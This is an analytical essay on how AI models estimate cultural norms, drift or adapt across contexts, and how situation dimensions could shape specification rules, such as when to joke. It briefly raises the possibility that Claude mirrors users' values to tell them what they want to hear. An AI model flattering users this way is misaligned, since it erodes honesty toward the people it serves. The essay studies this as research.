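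Averaging several models' estimates helped little because the models made similar errors, whereas people's errors varied enough that averaging their estimates helped a great deal. Panels that combined people and models did best. *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025), a separate study of mixed groups, found the same pattern.

The reason is a standard result about averages. If n estimates each have an error variance of σ², and any two errors correlate at ρ, then

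error variance of the average = σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

In the 2025 study, correlations between pairs of models ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, with a mean of 0.49. Averaging four such models leaves 62 per cent of the error variance (0.49 + 0.51/4), and adding more models cannot bring it below 49 per cent. If people's errors were uncorrelated, averaging four people would leave 25 per cent and averaging twenty would leave 5 per cent.

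A developer who uses one model to check another's judgements of what is appropriate will therefore miss many of the mistakes the two models share. Adding a few human reviewers would probably help, even if each is less accurate than the model.

### Ninety societies

Those results concern only the United States. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested GPT-5 and three later models on the 150 situated behaviours from the survey of 90 societies. Each model estimated the average rating of every behaviour in every society.

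Within a typical society, the models' estimates correlated with people's ratings at 0.83 to 0.87. This is the easier part of the task, because norms vary far more between situations than between societies. The researchers then checked, for each situated behaviour, whether the models could identify which societies were stricter about it. In the table, a spread of 1 means a model's estimates varied as much as people's ratings did.

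| Model | Spread across situated behaviours | Spread across societies | Correlation across societies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.58 | 0.49 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.42 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.33 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.51 | 0.47 | 0.33 |

All four models exaggerated the differences between situated behaviours and understated the differences between societies by more than half. Their estimates of which societies were stricter also correlated only weakly with the survey. Correcting for noise in both the survey and the models' answers raised these correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40, so survey noise isn't the main reason. On average, the models rated behaviours 0.19 to 0.64 points less acceptable than people did, on a scale five points wide, so an assistant that relied on its own estimates would tend to be too strict.

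Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey across societies at 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but at only 0.07 for talking. The models did better on behaviours that people consider vulgar, perhaps because people write more about how those behaviours differ between cultures. For the two behaviours that matter most to a text-based assistant, GPT-5's correlations were 0.42 for cursing and 0.16 for arguing.

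For 16 societies, the researchers also asked the models the questions in the local language. This made the estimates modestly more accurate, but the estimated differences between societies were still too small. The survey had used the same Arabic questionnaire in Algeria and Saudi Arabia, and none of the models reproduced the difference it found between the two countries, in either English or Arabic. Most people in the survey were students, so the researchers also asked GPT-5 specifically about university students, but this barely changed its accuracy.

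When the question named no society, three of the models gave estimates closest to their own estimates for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's were closest to its estimates for Australia, then the United States. But these default estimates were not especially close to Americans' actual answers. A user who doesn't mention a country may therefore get advice based on the model's picture of America, which is not very accurate.

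All four models now have successors, which may do better, but newer models don't necessarily improve on this. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse than GPT-5, although GPT-5 reasoned before answering and GPT-5.4 did not, which may explain the difference. For now, a developer who needs local norms should collect ratings from local people.

The questions in these benchmarks are also about human behaviour, whereas a specification governs a model's behaviour. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) tested whether the same norms apply to both, using the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to split money with another. Participants rated an equal split most appropriate whether a person or a model made the decision, but their ratings of the various splits differed between the two cases. Norms for people therefore seem a reasonable starting point for a model, but a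 developer should check whether they apply to the model too.

### What is left for a taxonomy to do

GPT-4.5 predicted American norms well without being given a situation profile. This is a challenge for anyone who wants to base a specification on situation characteristics. Even if DIAMONDS scores could predict appropriateness equally well, the model, like the scheduling agent, would gain little from inferring them first.

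A taxonomy therefore needs a justification other than better predictions. It might make rules easier for people to read. A user or a regulator can understand and dispute the rule "be more careful with jokes as Negativity rises" much more easily than a table of 555 estimates.

A taxonomy of situations might make rules for AI behaviour easier to check. To test a rule about humour, for example, testers could collect situations that people rate as high in Negativity, ask the model for a joke in each, and see whether it followed the rule. If the rule were just "behave appropriately", they would first have to decide what is appropriate in every test case.

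Finally, DIAMONDS might help a developer notice what a specification has left out. If the developer scored all the worked examples in its specification and found none high in both Duty and Deception, it could add one, such as an employee whose boss has told her to backdate an invoice. This works only for gaps that the dimensions can represent, so DIAMONDS would not reveal a lack of examples about power.

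### Wanted adaptation and unwanted drift

A model can estimate norms accurately and still not act on them, so researchers also need to test what models do when the situation changes. A change in behaviour isn't good or bad in itself. A model should be gentler with someone who is grieving, but it shouldn't be worse at arithmetic. What matters is

error = change in the model's behaviour − change that the situation calls for

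Most of the research so far measures how much models change their behaviour without establishing how much they should. Any change is unwanted drift when the situation calls for none, and when some change is needed, a model can still change too little, too much or in the wrong direction.

### Personality tests in twelve contexts

In *PTCBENCH*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave models a standard Big Five questionnaire before and after placing them in one of twelve contexts. Six were places (a bar, a restaurant, a campus, a home, a vehicle and a workplace) and six were life events (having a child, divorce, a new relationship, marriage, graduation and losing a job). The prompt told the model that it was in the place or had recently been through the event. The researchers tested four models and two systems for building AI agents, AutoGen and CAMEL, and collected 39,240 trait records.

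Without any context, the scores hardly varied between repeated tests, but unhappy life events changed them a good deal. After a "divorce", GPT-4o-mini's extraversion fell by 10.3 points and its neuroticism rose by 11.6, on scales that go up to 60. Claude Sonnet 4's conscientiousness and agreeableness each fell by more than 12 points. AutoGen's conscientiousness fell by nearly 20 points in several of the places.

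It is hard to say how much of this is drift. The prompt cast the model as someone who had just been divorced, and such a person might describe themselves as anxious and withdrawn. In a role-playing app, that answer could be what the user wants. An ordinary assistant would more likely be helping a user through a divorce, and drift would mean that it became less conscientious while doing so. PTCBench doesn't test this. AutoGen's results look more like drift, since users wouldn't want an agent to become careless just because it is in a restaurant.

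Yu and colleagues make an unreliable comparison when they conclude that life events often change models' personalities ten times as much as they change people's. Their summary coefficient for Claude Sonnet 4 after a divorce is 0.071, close to the human figure of 0.051, although they also report that some of its scores moved by more than 12 points. Their findings on reasoning are also inconsistent, since they describe worse performance on analytical tasks in stressful contexts but conclude that such contexts tend to improve reasoning.

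In another test, they first told GPT-4o-mini what personality to have. Adding a place lowered the model's conscientiousness score by about 1.6 points when they had asked for high conscientiousness, and raised it by about 1 point when they had asked for low. They interpret this to mean that the assigned personality limits how the model can change. A simpler explanation is that any additional text weakens the original instruction, so the model moves back towards its default. If so, a developer's instructions about character might also weaken as a conversation gets longer.

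### Roles, topics and internal features

Developers often assign a model a role, such as a sales assistant. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play a chat partner, a salesperson in an electronics shop or a customer there. They combined these roles with six personality instructions and three styles of expression, and generated 1,080 dialogues in English and 1,080 in Japanese. A second model rated the personality GPT-5.2 expressed.

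The role affected the personality GPT-5.2 expressed even when the prompt didn't specify one. The model came across as more conscientious when selling or shopping, and more open to ideas when chatting. In the English dialogues, the role accounted for about 42 per cent of the variation in expressed openness, more than the 25 per cent due to an explicit instruction to be open. For neuroticism, the explicit instruction accounted for about 93 per cent. The patterns were broadly similar in Japanese.

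This looks like wanted adaptation, since a customer asking about washing machines probably prefers a careful answer to an adventurous one. But the researchers did not ask any customers, and a model, not people, gave the ratings. The result also suggests that a specification should mention roles directly, since a role can change a model's behaviour more than an instruction about the trait.

In *Beyond Static Personas*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) studied what happens inside two small open models. They asked the models questions on 30 topics, instructing them to answer with opposite personalities, such as extraverted and introverted, and identified the artificial neurons that were more active for one personality than the other. These neurons differed as much between topics as between some of the Big Five traits. Questions on the same topic tended to activate similar neurons.

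The team used this to keep a model's personality steady. For each new question, their method finds the most similar topics and strengthens the neurons that matter for them. On the team's own test, SPBench, it scored 9.26 out of 10 for expressing the intended personality, compared with 9.09 for a method that adjusts neurons without considering the topic. The gain is small, but the method uses the situation as information to help the model avoid drift.

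However, a topic is only a rough guide to a situation. Someone asking about train times may be planning a holiday or leaving a violent partner. Both questions are about travel, but the situations have very different profiles and need very different answers.

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, used situations with a stronger basis in psychology, taken from a collection that other researchers had built by extending the Riverside Situational Q-sort, the list DIAMONDS is based on. For each situation, they had a language model write pairs of opposite reactions, such as one agreeable and one disagreeable. They then searched for internal features of another small model that were active for one kind of reaction and not the other.

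Strengthening or weakening such a feature changed the model's choices in a separate set of scenarios. The model originally chose the more extraverted option 45 per cent of the time. Strengthening the extraversion feature raised this to 66 per cent, and weakening the feature lowered it to 40 per cent. Openness hardly changed in either direction.

When the team made the model more agreeable, it got better at managing anger and worse at some tasks that required acting on its own initiative. This suggests that developers need to let agreeableness vary with the situation, because a model with one fixed level will perform worse in some situations. The experiment varied personality but held situations fixed, so it can't show whether a model's behaviour adapts to the situation.

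### Foul smells and moral judgements

Drift is easiest to identify when researchers change something that clearly shouldn't matter. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, borrowed this idea from experiments on people, some of which found that pleasant smells make people more helpful and lawnmower noise makes them less so. They assembled 30 short texts and 30 images as distractors, with ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant items in each set. One text might describe a picnic and another a foul smell.

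In one test, models read a distractor text, then the word "Later" and a moral choice. Some choices were easy, such as whether to help or ignore the victim of a hit-and-run. Models were less likely to choose the moral option after reading unpleasant distractors. The drop was largest in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. In easy cases, its probability of choosing the moral option fell by more than 30 percentage points on average.

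Most of Llama's 30-point drop had little to do with the texts being unpleasant. Every distractor lowered its score, including the pleasant ones, and no model scored much more than 10 points lower after an unpleasant text than after a neutral one. So about 20 of the 30 points came from having any irrelevant story in the prompt, which is still drift.

The researchers also asked models to judge other people's behaviour. Unpleasant texts made Qwen3-4B, another small model, over 20 points more likely to call an everyday action wrong than no distractor did, and over 15 points more likely than a neutral one did. The much larger GPT-4.1 showed no reliable change in these judgements. In both this test and the moral choices, the models had to answer without reasoning first. Larger models that reason first may be much less affected by such texts.

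The experiment points to a risk in writing rules about Negativity. Suppose a user complains that her kitchen drain stinks, then asks whether her brother was wrong to miss her birthday. A rule to be gentler when Negativity is high might reasonably affect the tone of the model's reply, but it should not affect whether the model thinks her brother was wrong. A specification that uses situation characteristics should therefore state which parts of the model's behaviour each one may change.

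### Values in real conversations

All of these tests used artificial prompts. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude models behave in actual use. From 700,000 conversations in one week of February 2025, they selected the 308,210 in which Claude's answers involved some judgement rather than just facts. A Claude model then labelled the values each answer expressed, such as "clarity" or "child safety", and identified 3,307 different values. Human reviewers checking a sample agreed with the labels 98.8 per cent of the time.

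Many values depended on the task. "Healthy boundaries" was unusually common when people asked for relationship advice, "historical accuracy" when they asked about controversial events, and "human agency" when they discussed the ethics of technology. Other values, especially transparency, helpfulness and thoroughness, appeared across most tasks.

Even these values varied considerably across tasks. The researchers measured stability by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of a value's frequency across tasks divided by its mean. Transparency was the most stable of Claude's values, with a coefficient of 1.23, so its standard deviation was 23% larger than its mean. Random variation in rare tasks may explain some of this.

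Claude also responded to the user's values. It often mirrored positive ones, such as "authenticity", but tended to answer "deception" with "honesty" and "ethical integrity". It strongly resisted the user's values in 3.0 per cent of the conversations, mostly when people made requests likely to break Anthropic's rules. This is some evidence that a model can respond to dishonesty without copying it, as a good assistant would when helping the tenant with the dishonest landlord.

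The study shows what Claude did, but it can't establish whether Claude was right. When Claude mirrored a user's values, it could have been responding to what the user cared about or telling them what they wanted to hear. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *Values in the wild*, gives the example of a worker who wants advice on a conflict with their boss. The model might emphasise assertiveness or workplace harmony. The better answer depends partly on how easily the boss could punish the worker, which the label "career advice" doesn't indicate.

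### Where the test situations came from

The next table shows which contexts each study used and how the researchers chose them.

| Study | Contexts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Six places and six life events | Earlier research on how places and events relate to personality |
| Nagao and colleagues | Three roles | The researchers' own choice |
| Wei and colleagues | 30 topics | Categories from UltraChat, a set of chatbot conversations |
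| Zhang and colleagues | Everyday situations | A collection extended from the Riverside Situational Q-sort |
| Shaw and colleagues | 60 texts and images, added to moral questions | Databases that people had rated for pleasantness |
| Huang and colleagues | Tasks in real conversations | Whatever users asked for |

None of these studies sampled situations to cover the dimensions of a validated taxonomy. Yu and colleagues cite DIAMONDS but did not use it to choose their contexts. Zhang and colleagues came closest, but they selected situations to bring out particular personality traits and did not report results by situation characteristic. Shaw and colleagues sampled distractors by measured pleasantness, but did not do the same for the situations the model had to judge.

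This makes the results difficult to generalise. A divorce is probably high in Negativity and Adversity and low in pOsitivity, so if a model behaves differently after one, the researchers can't tell which characteristic was responsible. A restaurant has almost no fixed profile, because people go there for first dates, business lunches and wakes. The real conversations best show what people use a model for, but nobody has scored them on situation characteristics.

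A better test would use pairs of situations that differ on one dimension but are otherwise as similar as possible. For example, a user might ask for help with a message to a friend who is late repaying £50. In one version the friend has an honest excuse, and in the other the user has good reason to think the excuse is a lie. Researchers would first ask people which parts of the model's answer should change, such as how much weight it gives the friend's excuse, and which should stay the same, such as its honesty. They could then use the same pair to measure both adaptation and drift. The rated scenarios in HEART-Bench might supply some of the material, but researchers would have to add ratings of power and formality.

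## Turning situation dimensions into norms for an AI model

OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to take context into account, but neither company appears to use psychological dimensions to describe it. Their documents describe a situation mainly by who is giving instructions, what product the model is part of, who is probably using it and what they have said so far. Psychologists would classify most of these as cues. Rules about dimensions such as Duty or Negativity would be worth adding only if they handle situations that rules about cues don't.

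### How the two specifications handle context

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included a chain of command for resolving conflicts between instructions. OpenAI's own rules come first, then those of the developer who builds a product on the model, then the user's. According to Mowshowitz, the October 2026 revision leaves this order largely unchanged. Users can override some of OpenAI's rules, but only explicitly. The weakest rules, called guidelines, are defaults that context alone can override.

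The revision's new subsection on context mostly concerns information a model has from memory, files and earlier conversations. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German news report, describes the subsection's main principles. A model should not bring up information merely because it is available, since it may be out of date, easy to misread or wrong for the audience. Nor should a model treat a single request as a lasting preference. A preference inferred only from context can never override an explicit instruction from the same or a higher level of authority.

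One of OpenAI's examples is an agent that pays a user's bills automatically but asks first if the bank details have changed. This rule links a cue directly to a behaviour. A rule about Deception would also cover a supplier who suddenly wants to be paid in gift cards, but the model would first have to recognise the deception, which the phone and scheduling systems could not do reliably.

Anthropic also distinguishes between operators, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. Operators can adjust many of Claude's defaults within limits that Anthropic sets. Since Claude usually can't verify who is writing, Anthropic suggests that it imagine everyone who might plausibly send a given message in that setting and choose the response that would be best across all of them. Anthropic wrote the constitution for its general-access models and notes that some specialised models do not fully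 fit it.

### Specialised models, information flows and a bank of norms

Leibo and colleagues doubt that developers should look for one standard of behaviour. They argue that a model meant to please every audience pleases none, and that many chatbots talk like corporate customer service representatives wherever people use them. They would prefer a market of many AIs that communities of users can customise.

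This would work well for products with a narrow purpose. It helps less with a general assistant, because the same person may ask a tax question, tell a joke and mention a bereavement in one afternoon. Even in a comedy-writing app, someone may ask for help with a eulogy.

Their theory also suggests two problems with deriving norms from dimensions. First, they consider what is appropriate to be partly arbitrary, so no set of scores would reveal a custom such as singing at Estonian funerals. Second, they note that appropriate behaviour can be unfair, citing research showing that women are asked to do thankless tasks, and agree to do them, more often than men. A model that had learned what usually seems fitting in an office might therefore suggest that a woman take the minutes.

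Contextual integrity is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. It describes a flow of information by its sender, its recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information, and the terms on which the sender shares it, such as in confidence. A flow is acceptable if it follows the norms of its setting. For example, a doctor may discuss a patient's illness with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer.

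OpenAI now uses the term in its specification. KIberblick reports that something suitable for a private reply may be out of place in an email or a shared document. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes OpenAI's example of a user who has told ChatGPT that she is pregnant and later asks for a message to her colleagues about changing restaurants. The model has to leave the pregnancy out of that message.

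If she were writing to her sister, who already knows, the model could mention it. Both messages are small, friendly tasks with nothing unpleasant about them, so their DIAMONDS profiles would be much the same. They differ only in the recipient, which contextual integrity takes into account, so it passes the separation test here while DIAMONDS fails. However, contextual integrity covers only what information may go where, so it can't be used to decide whether the message should be funny.

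*NORMBANK* (Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues, 2023) links 155,423 norms to settings and roles. The researchers gave American crowd workers a behaviour and a setting and asked in what circumstances people would find the behaviour expected, okay or unexpected. For example, drinking coffee in a café is fine for a customer but not for a barista on shift, and asking someone about their sex life is acceptable for a doctor during a check-up.

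A norm can depend on a combination of circumstances. People may usually drink soda while they work, and a waiter may usually drink soda, but a waiter who is busy serving may not. Ziems and colleagues call such norms non-monotonic, meaning that an additional fact can overturn a conclusion.

Situations vary in too many ways to list every case. NormBank has 129 settings, 404 conditions of the environment, such as noise or time of day, and 578 personal attributes. Choosing one of each gives about 30 million combinations, not counting roles or behaviours. Models trained on NormBank could extend it to new situations with some success, but the bank isn't very reliable. Independent evaluators judged only about half of its entries fully correct. In one case, a worker wrote that Cambodians honour their ancestors at Cambodian New Year, and an evaluator who didn't know the tradition disagreed.

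The labels also mix injunctive and descriptive norms, because "expected" covers both what duty requires and what people will very probably do. A developer would need to separate these two meanings before using the labels as rules.

### A rule about jokes

Joking is a good norm to try the dimensions on. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI is retiring most of its detailed guidance on style, which should now adapt to what people prefer. But few users mention whether they would like jokes, so a model still needs a default. Here is one that uses four DIAMONDS dimensions, each scored from 0 to 6:

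1. If Adversity or Negativity is 4 or higher, don't volunteer jokes. If the user asks for some, don't make fun of the cause of the trouble unless the user already has.
2. Otherwise, if Duty is 4 or higher, joke only on request, and briefly.
3. Otherwise, if Sociality is 3 or higher, joke freely.
4. Otherwise, follow the user's lead.

The reasons are that a joke can hurt someone who is suffering and interrupt someone who is busy, while among friends it is part of the fun. The thresholds are invented, and there is little evidence for the dimensions themselves. In Kamiloğlu's study, people found laughter more acceptable in sociable situations, but Negativity had no reliable effect on how acceptable they found sounds in general.

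The table applies the rule to four requests, with illustrative scores.

| Request | Duty | Adversity | Negativity | Sociality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team names for a quiz at a friend's birthday | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | Joke freely |
| A formula for a budget due in an hour | 6 | 0 | 3 | 1 | No jokes unless the user asks |
| A letter to a landlord who has invented damage | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | No jokes unless the user asks, and none about the dispute |
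| The funny parts of a eulogy for the user's father | 4 | 0 | 5 | 4 | Write the jokes, and follow the user's lead on death |

The last request is the comedian's eulogy, which fell under two conflicting lines when the rule was a list of cases. The rule based on dimensions seems to handle it correctly. Because Negativity is high, the model doesn't volunteer jokes, but it writes them here because the user asked for them. If she has already joked about the coffin, the model can too.

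With separate thresholds, a high Sociality score can't cancel out a high Negativity score. A combined rule, such as joking freely whenever Sociality is higher than Negativity, might look simpler, but it would allow jokes at a crowded wake, which could score 6 for Sociality and 5 for Negativity.

In OpenAI's scheme, this rule would fit best as a guideline. A user who wants coffin jokes from the start could then ask for them.

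### What the dimensions add

The rule covers situations that nobody thought to list. Suppose a beekeeper writes that her swarm has settled in the neighbour's chimney and that the neighbour is shouting at her through the letterbox. She is under attack and has something urgent to do, so the model should help her get the bees back and leave out puns.

It also gives the model reasons that people can understand. According to KIberblick, OpenAI expects its models to answer fully and accurately when users ask how they used context. A user who wonders why the model has become so serious could learn that she seemed to be working to a deadline. In the study by Kola and colleagues, people generally preferred explanations based on duty to ones based on cues, though they disliked hearing that a situation was stressful. An explanation is accurate only if the model followed the rule, which developers would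 have to check separately.

The dimensions are perhaps most useful for choosing test cases. If each of the four is either high or low, there are 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and the requests in the table cover only four. A birthday roast is an example of another combination, high in Adversity and Sociality but low in Duty and Negativity, because everyone insults the guest of honour, who asked for it and is enjoying herself. The first clause would stop the model from volunteering jokes there, even though jokes are the purpose of the event. A developer who tried this case would see the mistake and could drop Adversity from the clause, which would still cover the tenant's letter because the letter is also high in Negativity.

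Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases. A grid can help writers find better examples. The most useful ones are probably in cells where two clauses conflict, or just either side of a threshold.

### Equal profiles, different duties

Suppose a delivery driver in California has twice blacked out at the wheel and is afraid of losing his job. He tells his doctor, then his lawyer. In both conversations he is anxious, has a serious problem to deal with, has to think hard, and is talking to someone who is trying to help. The two conversations could easily have identical profiles on the situation dimensions.

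In California, a doctor who diagnoses a disorder that causes lapses of consciousness has to report it to the health authorities, but a lawyer who hears about the same blackouts has no such duty and must normally keep them secret. If the clinic and the law firm both use an AI model to prepare the next steps after a consultation, the model should remind the doctor to file a report, but it shouldn't draft one for the lawyer to send. Any rule that refers only to the situation's profile will get one of these cases wrong. Adding more psychological dimensions wouldn't help, because the difference comes from the law and not from how anyone experiences the conversation.

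The obvious reply is to add the role as a further field. In the notation of the separation test, the right behaviour would then be

b(s) = g(p(s), r(s))

where p(s) is the situation's profile and r(s) is the role of the person the model is helping. This rule can treat doctors and lawyers differently even when their profiles match. It may still need the place as well, since reporting laws differ between American states.

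A defender of the dimensions could add that they were never meant to settle legal duties. The joke rule correctly gives the same answer in both consultations, because the driver is equally frightened in each. Profiles seem better suited to the manner of a response, such as its tone, length and pace, than to what the model may do or disclose. This falls short of a complete set of rules, but it covers much of what users notice.

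### Authority, consent and age

Even the manner of a response can depend on things that DIAMONDS leaves out. One is power, as with the request to give up a free Saturday. A manager's joke about an employee's lateness needs more care than an employee's joke about the manager's lateness. Another is whether the colleague being roasted has agreed to it. The situation may look the same to the person writing the jokes either way, because they expect everyone to have a good time.

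The situation dimensions also omit the user's age. A 14-year-old and a 40-year-old may both ask for drinking jokes for a birthday party and describe equally cheerful, sociable evenings. OpenAI already has separate protections for teenagers, so it doesn't rely on the mood of a conversation to account for age.

All of these could be further fields. Power is worth scoring separately from role, because the only person who understands the payroll system may have a junior title and still be very hard to refuse. Consent and age are facts about people that someone would have to state or verify.

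The drawback is that the grid grows quickly. Suppose power has three levels (the user has more, less or the same), while consent and age have two each. The 16 combinations become 16 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 192. With ten roles there would be 1,920, which is too many test cases to write for one rule about jokes.

But most norms probably need only a few fields. The norms in NormBank average 2.63 conditions each, even though Ziems and colleagues paid workers a bonus for every condition they added. A rule about teasing might need only Negativity, power and consent, which would give 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 combinations. It is hard to know in advance which fields a norm needs, and a developer who leaves one out will run into a problem like the one with the two consultations.

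### Whose perception counts

People in the same situation can rate its Negativity differently, but the joke rule is written as if each situation had one score. Suppose an airline tells the model behind its help chat to be playful and use puns. A passenger writes that the airline has lost the suitcase with her wedding dress in it, and that the wedding is tomorrow. She would give the situation a 6 for Negativity, while the support team, who have already dealt with thirty lost bags that day, might give it a 2.

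Read literally, OpenAI's chain of command puts the airline's instruction first, because that instruction is explicit and the model only infers that the passenger would rather not have puns. However, Mowshowitz reports that the new specification discusses at length the need to follow the spirit of instructions as well as the letter. The airline was presumably thinking of people choosing a seat, so the passenger's distress is evidence about what the airline would want, and the model can drop the puns without overriding anyone. If the airline had written "use puns even when customers are upset", her perception of the situation would carry much less weight.

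When judging the user's own feelings, a model should usually give the user's perception more weight than an average observer's. Most people would rate chemotherapy as very negative, but a patient who jokes about her wig may be tired of solemn replies. According to a passage of the Model Spec quoted by Mowshowitz, a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency. The first clause of the joke rule accounts for the user's perception by letting the model joke about the trouble once the user has.

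Bystanders need a different approach, because they aren't in the conversation to give their view. Suppose a user wants a funny card for a colleague who has just been sacked. The user finds the situation hilarious (0 for Negativity), but the colleague is miserable (6). The average is 3, which is below the threshold, so a rule based on averages would let the model joke freely. Using the highest score of anyone affected would prevent this and would also fit OpenAI's definition of care, which according to Newsroom America includes attention to the circumstances of those affected.

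However, using the highest score is too cautious if it includes everybody. Few politicians enjoy being satirised, so the model would have to avoid political satire altogether. Counting only the people who will receive the joke, such as the colleague who opens the card, would be better. This leaves out people mocked behind their backs, and for them the model would have to consider consent instead.

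Users can also describe a situation wrongly. A pupil might claim that a classmate has agreed to be roasted, when he plans to post the jokes in a group chat to humiliate her. His description is of a cheerful party, so its profile is cheerful too. Anthropic's suggestion to imagine everyone who might send the message is useful here. Let q be the share of senders who are lying, b the benefit of the jokes to an honest sender, and h the harm done by a dishonest one. The model should write the jokes if

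(1 − q) × b > q × h

If 5 per cent of the people asking are lying, refusing is better only if the harm is more than 0.95 / 0.05 = 19 times the benefit. Jokes about the classmate's love of spreadsheets would fall well below that threshold, but jokes about her weight might exceed it, even though most of the people asking would be honest. The model could also ask what she is happy to be teased about, which would take an honest user a few seconds to answer.

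The same reasoning suggests that the model should doubt a claim more when wrongly believing it would do more harm. If someone pretends to be grieving, the model usually just misses a joke, so it can take distress at face value. It should be more doubtful of claims that make a harmful request look harmless. A role that a user merely types is no more trustworthy than any other claim, but a hospital can verify who is a doctor through its login system. Nobody can verify a Negativity score this way, which is another reason not to allow anything dangerous on the basis of one.

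### When one of the participants is an AI

Psychologists wrote the DIAMONDS scales for situations among people, so it is unclear how to score Sociality when a user is alone, telling a chatbot about her day. No one has settled whether the chatbot counts as company. If it does, the score may be 5, and the rule lets the model joke freely. If it doesn't, the score may be 0, and the model has to follow her lead.

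The Mating dimension raises the same problem in a companion app. A user may see romantic possibilities in the conversation, while the app's developer would say that no potential partner is present. The Duty dimension is ambiguous in another way, since the model may have work to do when the user doesn't. For example, someone browsing recipes for pleasure is under no obligation, even if the model has to search forty websites for her.

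One answer is to use the score the user would give. That makes sense for tone, since someone who enjoys the chat as company may also enjoy jokes. But it would give a lonely person who talks only to a chatbot the same Sociality score as a guest at a dinner party. A developer may want the model to treat them differently, since the lonely user might benefit from encouragement to ring a friend.

It seems better to reserve Sociality and Mating for relations between people and describe the user's relationship with the model in a separate field. Duty could refer only to the user's obligations, since the reason for limiting jokes is to avoid interrupting a busy user. These definitions change the scales, so researchers would need to check again that people score them consistently.

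The model's own behaviour can also distort the scores. If it makes a joke and the user politely replies "haha", the conversation is scored as more sociable, so the rule allows more jokes, and a few turns later the model is joking repeatedly with someone who only wanted a train time. A developer could avoid this circularity much as Rauthmann and colleagues did for people, by scoring what the user has volunteered and ignoring replies that only acknowledge the model's jokes.

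### Combining roles, dimensions and reasons

Most of these replies add something to the dimensions, so the result is a hybrid. For a model that helps clinics and law firms as well as the general public, part of it might read:

- Follow the reporting and confidentiality rules that apply to the professional you are assisting.
- Don't volunteer jokes when Negativity is high or when the user is busy.
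- The reason for the second rule is that jokes can hurt people who are suffering and interrupt people who are working. Where neither is a risk, the rule doesn't apply.

The table compares this combination with each of its parts.

| Specification | A case nobody listed | Equal profiles, different duties | Checking whether the model complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roles alone | No rule applies | Handled, if the role is known | Easy |
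| Dimensions alone | Handled, if the scores are right | Missed | Possible with rated test cases |
| Reasons alone | Handled, if the model judges well | Handled, if the model knows the law | Hard |
| Hybrid | Handled, if the scores or the model's judgement are right | Handled, if the role is known | Easy for duties, harder for tone |

Norms based only on roles would cover the two consultations but not the beekeeper, because her role of "neighbour" doesn't determine whether she wants a pun. Norms that give only reasons are the most flexible. They would have permitted jokes at the roast without a rewritten clause, and they can draw on the concerns that the survey of 90 societies found behind everyday norms, such as inconsiderateness. But if the model made a bad joke, a reviewer would struggle to tell whether it had ignored the reason or applied it differently from how the reviewer would.

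The parts of the hybrid can conflict, so the specification needs an order of priority. Duties that come with a role should outrank the model's own reasoning. Even if the model thinks the delivery driver is probably safe to drive, it should still remind his doctor about the report. Defaults based on dimensions should be weaker, so that a reason or a user's request can override them. The Model Spec already gives its rules different levels of authority, so OpenAI could fit all of this into its existing structure.

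Since current models can judge most everyday American norms without a profile, a specification with only roles and reasons might produce nearly the same behaviour as the hybrid. No published study seems to have compared these options, but the experiment would be fairly simple. A developer could write one version of the joke norm with roles and reasons and another that also includes the dimensions, then run the same model with each version on requests from all 16 cells, with several roles in each cell. People who had been in similar situations would rate the responses without knowing which version produced them. If the shorter version's responses were rated as highly, the developer could keep the dimensions for choosing test cases and leave them out of the text the model reads.
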